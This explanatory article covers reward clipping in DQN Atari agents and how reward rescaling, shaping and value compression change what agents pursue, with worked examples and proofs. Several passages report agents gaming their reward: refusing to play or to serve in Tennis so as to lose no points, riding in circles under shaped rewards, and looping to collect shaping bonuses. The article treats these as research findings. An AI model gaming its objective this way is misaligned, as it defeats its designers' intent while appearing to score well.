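# Reward clipping and score rescaling in game-playing agents: how they changed what the agents pursued

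## How an Atari agent is rewarded, and why DQN clipped the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, which in video game experiments usually comes from points scored in the game. Reward clipping means limiting each reward to the range from -1 to +1 before the agent learns from it. The practice spread with DQN (short for Deep Q-Network), an agent from the company DeepMind that in 2013 learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600 home console from the picture on the screen. DeepMind's researchers clipped the rewards so that one learning program could handle games with very different scoring scales. As a result, a one-point reward and a thousand-point reward count the same during learning, so the agent learns to collect many rewards, whatever each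 is worth. Later methods, among them Pop-Art normalisation and value rescaling, let agents learn from the full rewards. Researchers can therefore compare what agents pursue when they learn with and without clipping.

### Learning from points

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, where she eats pellets and, at certain moments, can eat the ghosts that chase her. The state is the situation at a given moment, which DQN represents as the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An action is a joystick position, with or without the fire button, and the console allows at most 18 actions. A policy is a way of choosing an action in every state.

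*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the software framework that gives the agent its points. The framework is built around an emulator, a program that imitates the old Atari console. It passes joystick movements to the game and returns the new screen and a reward. It defines the reward separately for each game, typically as the change in score from one frame to the next. If eating a pellet raises the score by 25, the reward is 25. Most of the time the score doesn't change, so the reward is zero.

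An agent that cared only about the next reward would play badly, because the moves that earn points often come well before the points do. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player has to pick up a swimmer and get back to the surface before the air runs out. For this reason the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

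Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues set it to 0.99 in a later DeepMind study, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). With that value, a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as the same reward now. DQN picks an action every fourth frame, and the games run at 60 frames per second, so 100 decisions take a little under seven seconds of play.

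The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. With good estimates of Q, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest value in each state. DQN gets its estimates from a neural network with one output for each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced DQN, plotted these estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimated value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked when the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy had gone.

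Nobody supplies the network with correct action values to copy. The algorithm computes a learning target from the reward it has just received and from the network's own estimate of what comes next:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Suppose the network values a move in Ms. Pac-Man at 400. The move catches a ghost worth 1,600 points, and the network values the best move in the next state at 300. The target is then 1,600 + 0.99 × 300 = 1,897, and the error, the gap between target and estimate, is 1,497. The algorithm now adjusts the network's weights so that its estimate for that move comes closer to 1,897. DQN makes such adjustments in batches of 32 remembered moments, which it draws at random from the last million frames of play.

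### One step size for every game

Clipping addresses a problem that arises when the same program has to learn many games with the same settings, which was the goal of this research. Bellemare and colleagues had proposed Atari as a test of general competence, in which researchers tune a method on a few games and then evaluate it on others. They tuned on five games and tested on fifty more. Mnih and colleagues likewise kept the network's design, the learning algorithm and nearly all the settings the same across their seven games. The only exception was Space Invaders, where the agent acted on every third frame instead of every fourth because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible to it.

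Atari games score points on different scales. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests, an agent pressing buttons at random averaged about -21 in Pong and about 33,000 in Atlantis. Individual rewards differ as much. Winning a point in Pong gives a reward of 1 and losing one gives -1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can give 1,600.

Such differences matter because each update changes every weight in the neural network by the product of three things: the step size (a small number fixed in advance), the error, and the sensitivity of the network's output to that weight. Early in training, when all estimates are near zero, the first point in Pong produces an error of about 1 and the first big ghost an error of about 1,600. With the same step size and sensitivity, the ghost changes the weights 1,600 times as much. Because all the network's estimates depend on shared weights, so large a change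 can undo what it has learned about other situations. Researchers can reduce the step size enough to prevent this, but the network would then learn Pong very slowly.

DQN's optimiser, RMSProp, partly corrects for this by dividing each weight's change by a running average of the size of recent changes. This works well when a game's rewards are uniformly large, but less well when they are mostly small and occasionally huge, because the average is still small when a huge reward arrives. Van Hasselt and colleagues later found that, without clipping, typical gradient sizes across 57 games spanned more than six orders of magnitude.

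### The rule

Mnih and colleagues made one change to the games' rewards, and only during training. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to -1, and left rewards of zero alone, so the agent learned from the sign of the reward.

The more familiar version of the rule comes from the team's 2015 article in *Nature*, which made DQN famous. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes it as clipping all rewards to the range from -1 to 1. Read literally, this sets any reward outside the range to the nearer limit but leaves a reward of 0.2 unchanged, whereas the 2013 wording would turn it into 1. The two rules give the same result unless a nonzero reward falls strictly between -1 and 1, which doesn't happen on Atari because the games count in whole points. They would differ on a task with fractional rewards, or if a programmer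 divided the scores by a constant before clipping.

The 2013 paper gives two related reasons for the change: clipping limits the size of the errors that drive learning, and this makes it easier to use one learning rate (or step size) across several games. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech, which credit the DQN co-author David Silver, add that clipping keeps the action values from growing too large. If rewards stay between -1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which sums to 100, so the network's outputs stay between -100 and 100 in every game.

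Mnih and colleagues warned in the same paper that clipping could affect the agent's performance, "since it cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". A dozen years later, Castro made the same point using rewards of 1 and 1,000, and added that the two may come from very different situations in the game.

Clipping can reverse which choice an agent should make. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a fork. One path leads to a pellet that she eats immediately for 25 points, with no further reward. The other leads to a 1,600-point ghost after 100 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ghost is worth about 586 points at the fork, so the agent should go for it. After clipping, the pellet is worth 1 and the ghost 0.37, so the agent should take the pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the general effect as optimising the frequency of rewards, whereas the score depends on their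 sum.

The effect of clipping depends on the game. In Pong, it leaves every reward unchanged. In games with rewards of different sizes, it assumes that an agent which scores often will also score highly. Van Hasselt and colleagues grant that this assumption is reasonable for Atari. But they object that clipping builds knowledge about one family of games into a method meant to be general, and that it sometimes changes the agent's behaviour. Their clipped Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, valued ghosts no more than pellets.

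### Clipping the error is a different step

The *Nature* article also describes error clipping, which is easy to confuse with reward clipping. It reports that it was helpful "to clip the error term from the update" to between -1 and 1. This error is the gap between the target and the estimate, so it is clipped after the reward has already gone into the target.

When OpenAI (2017) released its own version of DQN, it pointed out that the sentence about capping the error can be read in two ways. The wrong reading is to cap the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Above the cap the objective is flat, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from its largest mistakes. OpenAI knew of a DQN implementation that had done this and performed worse as a result. In the correct reading, the error is capped only where it multiplies the gradient, so a large mistake still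 moves the estimate in the right direction, but no harder than a mistake of size 1. This is equivalent to training with the Huber loss, which for an error δ equals ½δ² when δ is between -1 and 1 and |δ| - ½ otherwise.

In the ghost example above, error clipping alone would cut the error from 1,497 to 1 but leave the target at 1,897, so the estimate would still move toward 1,897 in many small steps. Reward clipping changes the target itself, because it replaces the reward of 1,600 with 1.

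Error clipping alone could have solved DQN's problem without changing the agent's goal only if outcomes were predictable. Suppose an action earns 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true average is 10. Under error clipping, each rare win counts as an error of at most 1, while the frequent misses keep lowering the estimate, which settles at about 0.11. If the reward is also clipped to 1, no error is larger than 1 and the estimate settles at 0.1, the correct average of the clipped rewards. The two steps therefore work well together, but error clipping is a poor substitute for reward clipping when large rewards are rare. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) lists both among the usual ways of controlling oversized updates, along with rescaling rewards and clipping gradients.

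### Training reward, game score and good play

Clipping makes the training reward, which the agent learns from, differ from the game score, which researchers use to judge the agent. Even without clipping, the game score is an imperfect measure of what people would call playing well.

In Bellemare and colleagues' first experiments with Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best of their simple policies and learning agents was one that in effect refused to play, since a player who does nothing loses no points. In Journey Escape, doing nothing scored 0, while the learning agents averaged between about -8,400 and -14,700. The framework needs a time limit for some games because an agent in Tennis could keep the match going forever by refusing to serve. These choices are sensible if only the score matters, but they aren't good play. Bellemare and colleagues also note that people often play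 without trying to maximise their score, which makes human scores an imperfect standard for comparison too.

Clipping made the training reward differ from the game score, but Mnih and colleagues evaluated DQN on the unmodified games, with full points. During evaluation, DQN made a random move 5% of the time. The table gives average scores for DQN and for random play, and the median score of an expert human after about two hours with each game.

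| Game | Random play | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | -20.4 | 20 | -3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

So an agent that never received a training reward larger than 1 scored thousands of points in some games and beat the human in three. It scored far below the human in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the long-range strategies these games demand. Clipping may also have contributed, but they report no run without it, so the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

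The agent also gives later rewards less weight, while the game score counts every point equally. An agent trained on unclipped rewards with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 would therefore still be pursuing something other than the final score. Castro observes that discounting alone gives most agents a different objective from the one used to evaluate them, and recommends that researchers report both the discount factor used in training and the one implied by the evaluation, which is normally 1 for Atari.

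## Theory: which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

An optimal policy gives the highest expected return under a given reward. If researchers change the reward and the same policies stay optimal, the agent still has the same goal, at least in principle. A few kinds of change keep the same policies optimal in any game, but clipping does so only in some games.

A small made-up game shows the difference. The agent can either eat three pellets worth 10 points each, one per step, or eat one ghost worth 200 points in a single step. The game ends after either. The discount factor is 1, so a later reward counts as much as an immediate one. The pellets bring 30 points and the ghost brings 200, so the optimal policy is to eat the ghost. Clipping reduces the reward for each pellet and for the ghost to 1. The pellets then bring 3 points and the ghost brings 1, so the optimal policy is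 to eat the pellets. Delay contributed to the reversal in the earlier example of the distant ghost, but here clipping alone causes it.

### Multiplying every reward by a positive number

Suppose a programmer multiplies every reward by the same positive number c. The return becomes

cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + … = c(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

so every policy's expected return is c times what it was, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Dividing the rewards in the example by 200 gives 0.15 for the pellets and 1 for the ghost. The number does have to be positive. Multiplying by zero makes all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number reverses their order.

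An agent may still find the optimal policy harder to learn at one reward scale than at another. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues showed this in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a chain of nine positions. The agent starts in the middle. It loses 1 point for moving left, earns more for moving right the further right it is, and earns a bonus of 9 for reaching the right end. The researchers multiplied all the rewards by various constants and gave each agent 5,000 steps. A standard agent did much worse when the rewards became far smaller or far larger than 1, although the optimal policy was the same at every scale. They add that choosing a new learning rate for each scale would have solved the problem in a task this small, but isn't enough in larger ones.

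Dividing each game's scores by a constant, instead of clipping them, would therefore have left the optimal policy unchanged in DQN. But the designers would have had to know the scale of each game's scores in advance, and division keeps the ratio between large and small rewards the same. In a game with rewards of 10 and 25,000, dividing by 25,000 shrinks the smaller reward to 0.0004, which has almost no effect on learning. Pop-Art, described in a later section, solves the first of these problems by learning the scale during training.

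### Adding the same number to every reward

Now suppose the programmer adds a number b to the reward at every step, including the steps that paid nothing. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, this adds

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

to the return. Every policy receives the same bonus, so their order doesn't change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that adjust the settings of an optimisation algorithm, gives the same expression for the shift in the agent's action values.

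A constant can still affect how the agent learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports an experiment on a toy task in which the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Subtracting a constant from every reward made learning much faster there, and the agent outperformed one with a purpose-built exploration method. The subtraction lowers the true action values below the network's initial guesses. Untried actions then look better to the agent than ones it has tried, so it explores them. Adding a constant has the opposite effect and makes the agent favor actions it has already tried.

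*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) states in one lemma that neither scaling the rewards nor adding a constant to them changes the optimal policy. The part about adding a constant is true only if the task goes on forever or lasts for a time that the agent can't influence.

Most games do end, and how soon depends on how the agent plays. Adding a positive constant b to the reward at every step therefore favors longer games. In the pellet game, eating the pellets takes three steps and eating the ghost takes one. If b is 100, the pellets bring 330 and the ghost 300, so eating the pellets becomes the better choice. Any b above 85 has this result, because 30 + 3b is then larger than 200 + b.

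Subtracting a constant from the reward at each step gives the agent a reason to end the game early. Suppose the game has no ghost, but has a button that ends it at once for no points. After subtracting 11 from the reward at each step, the three pellets bring a total of −3, so the best policy is to press the button. Clipping avoids this particular problem because it leaves a reward of zero unchanged.

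### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that aren't constant. An agent that earns points only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time before first reaching it, so they give it small extra rewards for progress along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

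Klassen reproduces the problem on a short chain of positions where the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point by stepping forward and back, and repeat this forever, so without discounting it does better by never reaching the goal.

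Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives, on top of the normal reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's chain, the designer could give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4, because the agent loses the 3 points it gained by stepping forward. Going forward and back earns a total of −2, as it did before the shaping.

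The proof is a matter of adding up the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state on the path. The sum telescopes, leaving only its first and last terms. In an endless task with γ below 1, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), approaches zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. At any state s, the shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the same action still has the highest value.

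Klassen points out that the same equations hold for every policy, optimal or not, so shaping preserves good policies as well as optimal ones. This matters because real agents rarely find an optimal policy.

In a game that ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't always vanish. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this term depends on where the game ends and can therefore change the optimal policy. In the pellet game, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 50 after the first pellet and 100 after the second. If it returns to 0 when the game ends, the extra rewards on the pellet path are +50, +50 and −100, which sum to zero, and the ghost path still earns more, 200 to 30. If the designer instead gives the end of the pellet path a potential of 200, the extra rewards are +50, +50 and +100, and the pellet path earns more, 230 to 200. The usual remedy is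 to set the potential of every final state to zero.

This also explains why adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks without final states but can change it in tasks that have them. If every state has the same potential φ, the extra reward at each step is γφ − φ, which is constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that adding a constant is therefore a case of potential-based shaping when the task has no final states. When the task has final states, the potential must drop to zero at the end, so shaping would give the agent one last correcting reward, which is missing if the programmer only adds a constant.

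The guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that many current systems revise their extra rewards during training, and reviews when the guarantee still holds.

Clipping isn't a form of potential-based shaping. In the pellet game, it lowers the pellet path's total reward by 27 and the ghost path's by 199. Potential-based shaping with zero potential at the end would change both totals by the same amount, because both paths begin in the same state.

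### The general test

According to the abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. A designer who knows nothing about the game can therefore be sure only that these changes will leave the best policy unchanged.

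With a particular game in hand, more is possible. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes preserve the optimal policies of a given task. They were studying how to infer a reward from human behaviour, and wanted to know how far an inferred reward could differ from the true one and still be good enough. Let R₁ be the old reward and R₂ the new one. The change is safe if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to every state so that, for every action a,

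the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s)

and the two sides are equal for exactly those actions that were optimal under R₁. The number Ψ(s) turns out to be the best return that the agent can expect from state s under the new reward. So the new rewards may differ from the old ones in any way at all, provided that the best actions in each state are the same as before.

The clipped pellet game fails this test. Nothing follows the ghost, so Ψ at the starting point would have to equal 1, the clipped reward for eating it. But going for the pellets brings about 3, which is more than 1, and the condition doesn't allow any action to exceed Ψ. (The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1, but any value close to 1 gives the same result.)

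The test is exact but hard to use in advance, because it depends on the optimal actions, which the agent is supposed to find. It does show that whether clipping changes the best policy depends on the game.

### Transforming each reward separately

Clipping transforms each reward separately. Other functions can do this less crudely, for example by keeping all rewards in the same order and leaving zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues conclude that even these functions "are not, in general, optimality preserving". The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and transforming each reward can change which of two policies has the larger sum.

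Hester, Vecerik and their colleagues at DeepMind used such a function in an agent that learned Atari games partly from recordings of a human player. They found that DQN's clipped rewards were the reason why the human beat it in many games. In Private Eye, for example, DQN had no reason to prefer actions that paid 25,000 points to actions that paid 10. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, therefore replaced clipping with a logarithm:

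training reward = sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

|r| is the size of the reward, and the sign keeps negative rewards negative. A reward of 10 becomes about 2.4, and a reward of 25,000 becomes about 10.1. The two rewards are now distinguishable, and both are small enough for the network to handle.

In the pellet game, however, the logarithm doesn't restore the right choice. Three pellets give a total reward of 3 × log 11, or about 7.2, while the ghost gives log 201, or about 5.3. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so the agent in effect compares 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 with 201. It would prefer the ghost to 30 points' worth of pellets only if the ghost were worth more than 1,330 points. Likewise, in Private Eye, five rewards of 10 would outweigh one of 25,000.

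The table shows the result of applying several functions to each reward in the pellet game. The last column gives how many pellets the agent would need to be offered before it preferred them to the ghost.

| Function applied to each reward | Three pellets | One ghost | Pellets needed to beat the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 200 | 21 |
| Square root | 9.5 | 14.1 | 5 |
| log(1 + r) | 7.2 | 5.3 | 3 |
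| Clipping | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Square | 300 | 40,000 | 401 |

The square root gives the right answer for three pellets but the wrong one for five. Squaring errs the other way and makes the agent chase the ghost even when it could eat 399 pellets worth 3,990 points instead. The logarithm lies between no transformation and clipping. Hester and colleagues used it for all the agents in their experiments, including the ones they compared theirs against, so their results don't show how much the logarithm helped. They reported ordinary game scores throughout.

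When scores come in whole points, only multiplying every reward by a constant can leave the best policy unchanged in every game. Let f be the function applied to each reward, with f(0) = 0. One reward of 2 is worth as much as two rewards of 1, so f(2) must equal 2f(1). Likewise, f(3) must equal 3f(1), and so on, so f multiplies every reward by f(1). Suppose instead that f(2) were slightly less than 2f(1), and consider a game with two paths. The first gives a long series of 2-point rewards plus one extra point. The second gives two 1-point rewards for each 2-point reward on the first path, but no extra point. The first path has the higher score, but f makes each 2-point reward worth slightly less than two 1-point rewards. In a long enough series, these losses add up to more than the extra point is worth, so the agent picks the second path. If f(2) were slightly more than 2f(1), a similar game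 would lead the agent to choose 2-point rewards over a higher score in single points.

Skalse and colleagues use a similar tie in a proof about ranking stretches of play. One action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, so taking the first action twice is worth as much as taking the second once. Only multiplying the rewards by a positive number preserves such a tie.

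This changes if the function acts on the total, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two totals. The logarithm of 1 plus the total is about 3.4 for the pellets and 5.3 for the ghost, so the ghost is still worth more. An agent that learns step by step never handles the finished total, but value rescaling, covered in the next section, comes close to this by compressing the action values instead of the rewards.

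### Single rewards and chance

If a game gives only one reward and the agent knows what reward each action will bring, any strictly increasing function of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because there is no sum to distort. Clipping can still fail in this case because it maps many different rewards to the same number.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simplified version of the game Bowling in which the player throws a single ball and earns a point for each pin. Under the original reward, the best policy knocks down as many pins as possible. After clipping, hitting one pin and hitting all ten both earn 1, so any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. The original best policy is still optimal, unlike in the pellet game, but the agent has no reason to look for it once it can reliably hit a single pin.

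When outcomes depend on chance, the agent can go from being indifferent to preferring the worse throw. Suppose one throw always hits exactly one pin, while another hits all ten pins nine times out of ten and otherwise misses. The first throw averages 1 point and the second averages 9. With clipped rewards, the averages are 1 and 0.9, so an agent that learns perfectly will choose the first throw.

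Taking the logarithm of rewards has the same problem. If a ghost hunt pays 200 points but succeeds only one time in ten, it is worth 20 points on average, twice as much as a guaranteed pellet. After the logarithm, the hunt averages about 0.5, less than the pellet's 2.4. Skalse and colleagues show that a designer may move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, so paying a flat 20 points for every hunt, successful or not, would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Clipping and logarithms don't preserve it, because they lower the average of a rare large reward much more than that of a frequent small one.

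### When clipping does no harm

Clipping leaves the best policy unchanged when all nonzero rewards in a game have the same size. If every gain is +50 and every loss is −50, clipping turns them into +1 and −1, which is the same as dividing by 50. In Pong, the rewards are already +1 and −1, so clipping changes nothing.

Clipping is also harmless when any policy that collects the most rewards also collects the most points. If the agent in the pellet game could eat the pellets and then the ghost, it would earn 230 points in four rewards, and no other policy would earn more points or more rewards. Clipping changes the best policy only when going for one reward means giving up another or, with discounting, waiting longer for it. Hessel and colleagues similarly say that clipping can work well when the frequency of rewards is a good stand-in for their sum, but can produce suboptimal policies when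 it isn't.

If a game has no negative rewards, the ratio of its smallest nonzero reward, m, to its largest, M, limits how much of the score an agent can lose to clipping. When m is at least 1 point, clipping turns every nonzero reward into 1, so a policy that is optimal after clipping collects at least as many rewards as the best-scoring policy. It earns at least m for each, and the best-scoring policy earns at most M for each, so it gets at least m/M of the best possible score. In the pellet game this guarantees 5%, and the agent gets 15%. With rewards of 10 and 25,000, the guarantee falls to 0.04%.

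Even this guarantee fails when rewards can be negative. For example, a path that gives 10 points twice and then takes away 1,000 loses 980 points overall. Its clipped rewards add up to +1, so the agent would choose it over doing nothing.

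## Theory: compressing the value instead of the reward

Clipping and logarithms distort an agent's choices because they change each reward before the agent adds the rewards up. Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and compressed the action values, Q, instead. Their method, value rescaling, trains the network to output h(Q) in place of Q, where h is a function that shrinks large numbers. For an action worth 10,000 points, the network learns to output about 199.

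### Decompress, add the reward, compress again

Under value rescaling, the network's output for the best action in the next state is a compressed number, so the algorithm can't add the reward to it directly, as DQN does. It first applies the inverse function h⁻¹, which turns the output back into points. It then multiplies by γ, adds the raw reward and compresses the result:

y = h(r + γh⁻¹(max q(s′, a′)))

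Here q is the network's output, a compressed action value. Pohlen and colleagues call this rule the transformed Bellman operator, after the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. Their compression function is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

The square root does most of the compressing, and the two 1s make h(0) equal to 0. A loss is compressed as much as a gain of the same size and keeps its minus sign. The small term εz stops the curve from becoming too flat at large values. The inverse has an exact formula too:

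h⁻¹(x) = sign(x)(((√(1 + 4ε(|x| + 1 + ε)) − 1) / 2ε)² − 1)

The last column of this table gives roughly how many points one extra unit of output stands for.

| Value in points, z | Compressed value, h(z) | Points per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 95 |

In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, catching a 1,600-point ghost gave a target of 1,897 points for a move whose estimated value was 400. The network now outputs 23.0 instead of 400 for that move, and 19.3 instead of 300 for the points predicted after the ghost. The algorithm converts 19.3 back to 300, gets the same target of 1,897 and compresses it to 61.5. The error is therefore 38.5 instead of 1,497, although the ghost still counts for its full 1,600 points. Pohlen and colleagues wanted this reduction because widely varying targets can make DQN's learning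 diverge.

Compression shrinks differences between high values the most. An extra 10-point pellet raises the output by 2.4 for an action otherwise worth nothing, but by only 0.15 for an action worth about 10,000 points. The network therefore has to be very accurate at high values to reflect the difference a pellet makes.

In the pellet game from the previous section, value rescaling correctly ranks the 200-point ghost above the three pellets. The pellets add up to 30 points before the final compression, so the network learns 4.9 for the pellet path and 15.2 for the ghost. If the programmer applied the same h to each reward separately, seven pellets, worth 70 points in total, would outweigh the ghost. With value rescaling it takes 21 pellets, as it does under the game score.

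### Why the best policy survives when nothing is random

Pohlen and colleagues prove that value rescaling keeps the optimal policy in two cases. In the first, h only multiplies its input by a positive number α. The target is then α(r + γq/α) = αr + γq, which is the target for ordinary learning with every reward multiplied by α. The previous section showed that multiplying rewards this way never changes the best policy, whether or not outcomes depend on chance.

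The second case covers any strictly increasing h, provided that the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has only one possible outcome. Let T stand for the ordinary update, which replaces every action value by the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible outcomes. Let T_h stand for the same update with compression. The optimal action values Q* are the ones that T leaves unchanged, so Q* = TQ*. Applying h to both sides gives

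h(Q*) = h(TQ*) = h(T(h⁻¹(h(Q*)))) = T_h(h(Q*))

The middle step inserts h and h⁻¹, which cancel each other. The last step uses the definition of T_h, which decompresses the values, updates them, and compresses the result. The compressed optimal values are therefore the ones that T_h leaves unchanged. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest value before compression also has the highest value after it.

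This proves that the agent's estimates stay at h(Q*) once they reach it. They also converge to it from any starting point. The decompression at the start of each T_h update undoes the compression at the end of the previous one, so n updates are equivalent to decompressing once, applying T n times and compressing once. Repeatedly applying T converges to Q* whenever γ is below 1, so repeatedly applying T_h converges to h(Q*).

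### What chance changes

If an action has several possible outcomes, T_h compresses each one and then averages the results. The proof requires the opposite order, h(TQ*), which averages the outcomes first and then compresses the average. For gains, h flattens as it rises, so the average of the compressed outcomes is lower than the compressed average (Jensen's inequality).

Suppose the agent can take a sure 100 points, or an even chance of 250 points or nothing, and the game ends after either. The gamble is the better choice because it averages 125 points. But the sure reward has a compressed value of 10.05, while the gamble's compressed value averages (17.34 + 0)/2 = 8.67, so the agent takes the sure 100. Decompressing 8.67 gives about 78, so the agent values the gamble at about 78 points. It would gamble only if the prize were above about 320 points, even though the gamble is the better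 choice for any prize above 200.

The size of the stakes also matters. The next table shows the same choice at four scales, and the prize is always two and a half times the sure reward.

| Sure reward | Its compressed value | Prize at even odds | Average compressed value of the gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.42 | 25 | 2.17 | Sure reward |
| 100 | 10.05 | 250 | 8.67 | Sure reward |
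| 1,000 | 40.6 | 2,500 | 37.0 | Sure reward |
| 10,000 | 199 | 25,000 | 204 | Gamble |

The agent gets the last one right because of the term εz. This term contributes about as much to h as the square root does at 10,000 points, and more above that, so h becomes closer to a straight line and distorts less.

Future points also reduce the distortion, because the agent compresses the whole remaining return. Suppose the agent will collect another 1,000 points whatever it chooses, with no discounting. The sure option now has a compressed value of h(1,100) = 43.2, while the gamble averages h(1,250) and h(1,000), which is 43.8, so the agent takes the gamble. The bias is therefore most serious when a gamble decides most of the remaining return, for instance near the end of a game or when rewards are rare.

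Value rescaling thus solves the problem of adding up rewards but only part of the problem of chance. In the earlier bowling example, an agent using it correctly prefers the throw that usually hits all ten pins. But as with the logarithm, the agent still prefers a guaranteed pellet to the ghost hunt that earns 200 points one time in ten.

For losses the bias is reversed. A sure loss of 100 points has a compressed value of −10.05, while an even chance of losing 250 points or nothing has an average compressed value of −8.67. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even though the gamble loses 125 points on average. The agent also gives too little weight to rare, large losses. A single bet that wins 1 point 99 times out of 100 and otherwise loses 150 has an expected score of about −0.5, but its average compressed value is about +0.3, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. The bias again depends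 on the total. If the agent still expects 1,000 points later, a loss of 100 or 250 leaves the total positive, and the agent correctly accepts the sure loss.

Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that when the environment is random, the updates may settle on something other than h(Q*). Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2022) prove in *Conjugated Discrete Distributions for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that for any compression function that treats gains and losses symmetrically and flattens as gains grow, the agent learns a suboptimal policy in some finite environment. The gamble above is such an environment for this h.

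Researchers often add randomness to Atari games. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) did this in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* by repeating the agent's previous action instead of its new one 25% of the time. An outcome can also look random to an agent that sees only the last few screens, because different situations may look the same.

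### Other equations, other goals

van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, place value rescaling in a wider family. The ordinary equation adds the reward to γ times the next state's value. A designer can transform the reward, as clipping does, or replace the multiplication by γ with a curve, or transform the whole sum, as value rescaling does. In each case, they stress, the equation defines what the values mean. An agent that solves the compressed equation perfectly in the gamble above has made no mistake by that equation's standard. It has solved a different problem from maximising the expected score.

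Their example uses a curved discount, which replaces γv by (v + 1)^γ − 1 for a positive value v. One action always leads to a state worth 1. The other leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the game, so its average value is 2. Ordinary discounting always favours the second action. With the curved discount, if γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the sure action is worth √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the gamble is worth 0.1 × (√21 − 1), or about 0.36. The agent becomes cautious, though the designer only meant to change how it discounts the future.

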